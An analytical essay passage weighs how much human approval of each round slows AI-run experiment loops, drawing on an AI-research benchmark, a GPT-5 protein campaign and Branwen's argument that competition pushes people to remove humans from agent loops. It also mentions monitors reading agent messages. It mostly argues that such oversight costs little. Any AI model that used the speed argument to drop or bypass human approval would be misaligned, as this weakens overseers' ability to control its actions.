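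A more recent comparison comes from AI research, where an experiment often consists of training a small model. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well language models choose such experiments. The model under test, called the Researcher, designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is the same in every test, so differences in the results come mainly from the choice of experiments. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

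Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the Researcher's job and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as their baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score 2.3 times as efficiently, using less than half as much computing (95% interval for the efficiency ratio: 1.15 to 4.37). So on tasks like these, having a person design the experiments would slow the work even if the processor never sat idle waiting for them.

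The experts were still better at telling real improvements from random variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A split loop could include this check in the analysis service, which would require a few repeated runs but no extra decisions.

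### Splitting design from execution

*TasteVal* also directly tests one of the proposed splits. To see whether the division of labour was worsening models' results, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 doing both jobs itself with Opus 4.8 as a Researcher working through the Coder, which is also Opus 4.8. They ran each arrangement six times on every task.

| | Separate Researcher and Coder | One agent doing both |
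|---|---|---|
| Efficiency relative to the best human attempts | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Average model fees per attempt | $190 | $101 |

The efficiency ratio between the split arrangement and the single agent is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67. The difference is well within the noise, and the test can't rule out a sizeable loss or gain. The single agent ran about three times as many training runs, scored its work about half as often, and was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the scores. The split arrangement cost nearly twice as much, partly because it included two monitors that read the messages in each direction and an assistant that answered the Researcher's questions.

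This is encouraging for the proposal, but the test covers only part of it. The Researcher still designs and selects the experiments, interprets the results and keeps notes, and nobody approves anything between rounds. The efficiency figure includes only the hours when the processor is busy, so time spent exchanging messages uses up part of the 120-hour limit without lowering measured efficiency. The result suggests that a separate execution service need not make the choice of experiments worse, but it doesn't show how many hours the handoffs add.

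### Six rounds at Ginkgo

The protein campaign with GPT-5 also separated design from execution, and it gives a better idea of the calendar time involved. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people chose the scientific objective and set the limits. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the reagents, and loaded and unloaded the machines.

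Smith and colleagues ran between 32 and 146 plates in each of the six rounds, with 78 recipes on each plate and four copies of each recipe. The six months of work cut the cost of the protein by 40%.

Nobody had to approve each round, so the time approval would add is an estimate. The table is based on assumed times of a day's wait for each round, ten minutes to read a plate or one minute to read a recipe.

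| What a person approves | Decisions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each round | 6 | 6 days of waiting |
| Each plate | 480 | 80 hours of reading |
| Each recipe | 29,527 | 492 hours of reading |

Adding six days would have lengthened a six-month campaign by about 3%, and adding three days to the last three rounds, which took only two months, would have lengthened them by 5%. Reading every plate would take about three hours a week over six months, and one person could do it while the robots worked through plates already approved. Reading every recipe would take 19 hours a week. That would not necessarily delay the robots much either, but few people could read a thousand recipes a week and still notice a bad one.

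The split may add less than six days, because the loop often depended on people anyway. A colleague could have reviewed the next plates while others were buying ingredients or improving the lysate between rounds. The reactions took up little of the six months. A plate normally incubated for 20 hours, so six rounds would need only five days of incubation if all the plates in a round ran together.

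A person could have taken over one step of the campaign, the selection of designs. Some of GPT-5's designs failed the validation program, so Smith and colleagues generated about twice as many as they needed and chose among those that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as principal investigator, scored the designs. In the next two, the choice was random. In the last, the designs were scored by comparing GPT-5's reasoning with a rubric written by human experts. The cost per gram fell in every round. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the second model's scores identified better designs, so a chemist making the choice instead would probably have done little harm.

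It is harder to tell how much the campaign gained from having so little human selection. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had web access, data-analysis tools and a paper by the team that held the previous record, along with the new DNA and better lysate. According to Buntz, Michael Jewett, who led that team, described the resulting recipe as "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 had proposed one of the important substitutions before it saw the paper, so it did contribute ideas. But so much changed at once that nobody can attribute the 40% saving to the speed of the loop.

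### Branwen's argument for agents

A small delay can still matter if a competitor avoids it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, argues that agent AIs, which act for themselves, will displace tool AIs, which only advise people. His two main reasons concern speed and learning.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from improving one of its steps. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Branwen illustrates this with chess teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves, later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and eventually they lost games through their own mistakes.

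The argument about learning is more ambitious. An agent can choose which data to collect and so concentrate on what it is most uncertain about, while a tool has to learn from the data it is given. An agent can also do anything a tool can by taking no action. Branwen concludes that, with enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should be at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so. People who use agents would then have both advantages.

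Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a reaction starts above some unknown temperature, and a chemist wants to locate that temperature to within 1% of the possible range. An evenly spaced grid takes about 100 tests, while repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range takes seven. Branwen cites a general result of this form, in which the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

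However, the split loop can use the midpoint method too. Each test depends on the previous result, but a fixed rule can calculate the next midpoint, or a person can approve it. If a test and an approval each take a day, the search takes 14 days, compared with 100 for a grid tested one temperature at a time. The argument about learning is therefore much stronger against fixed lists of experiments than against splitting the loop. It also depends on experiments being scarce. If the robots can test all 100 temperatures at once, the grid takes one day, while the midpoint method takes seven even with no approvals.

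The argument about speed applies directly, but its strength depends on the laboratory. Removing the person makes a campaign with weekly rounds and one-day approvals at most 1.14 times as fast. The estimated gain for Ginkgo is about 3%. With 15-minute measurements and 30-minute waits, removing the person makes the campaign three times as fast, and a laboratory in a race would be under real pressure to do so.

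That pressure will grow as robots improve. If better equipment cut each weekly round to 17 hours, ten rounds would take seven days without approvals and 17 with them. The ten days of approvals would then more than double the length of the campaign, compared with adding a seventh when rounds took a week. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, and both are stronger in work with pathogens than in most other laboratory research.

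### Cells, animals and trials

Faster robots cannot shorten every step in developing a medicine. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, treat part of a project's length as fixed by biology:

$$\text{total time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{acceleration}} + \text{non-compressible time}$$

The last term covers processes such as cell growth, the development of animal models and tumour progression. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mostly mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which cannot be shortened. If AI made the mental work 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast, the project would still take 3.6 months, and those three months of biological processes would account for 83% of that.

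Ten days of approvals would add less than 1% to the length of the original project and about 9% to the accelerated one. The true figure will probably be closer to the lower end for some time, because Hebenstreit and colleagues took their speedups from the upper range of published results, and seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the speedup for running experiments was too high. One pointed to a study that had to wait three months after treatment to measure an effect.

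Institutions also add delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days, which at the usual pace would take up at least half of the 100 Days Mission. Vaccine trials then have to recruit volunteers and wait to see who becomes infected. Ten more days of laboratory approvals would have added at most 5% to the 199 days before the Bundibugyo vaccine entered its efficacy trial. Those ten days would have added nothing if the factory or the trial permits were going to take longer than the laboratory campaign anyway.

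Approvals could take ten days out of a hundred, but that is close to a worst case, in which every decision takes a full day and all other work waits for it. In an emergency, a laboratory could have reviewers on call around the clock. If each decision then took an hour, ten of them would use 0.4% of the hundred days. The difficult cases are fast searches early in the work, such as simulated screens of candidate molecules or measurements that take minutes, where having a person approve every round could make the search several times longer. People would have to approve larger batches, or set limits for the campaign and leave the individual rounds to a fixed rule.
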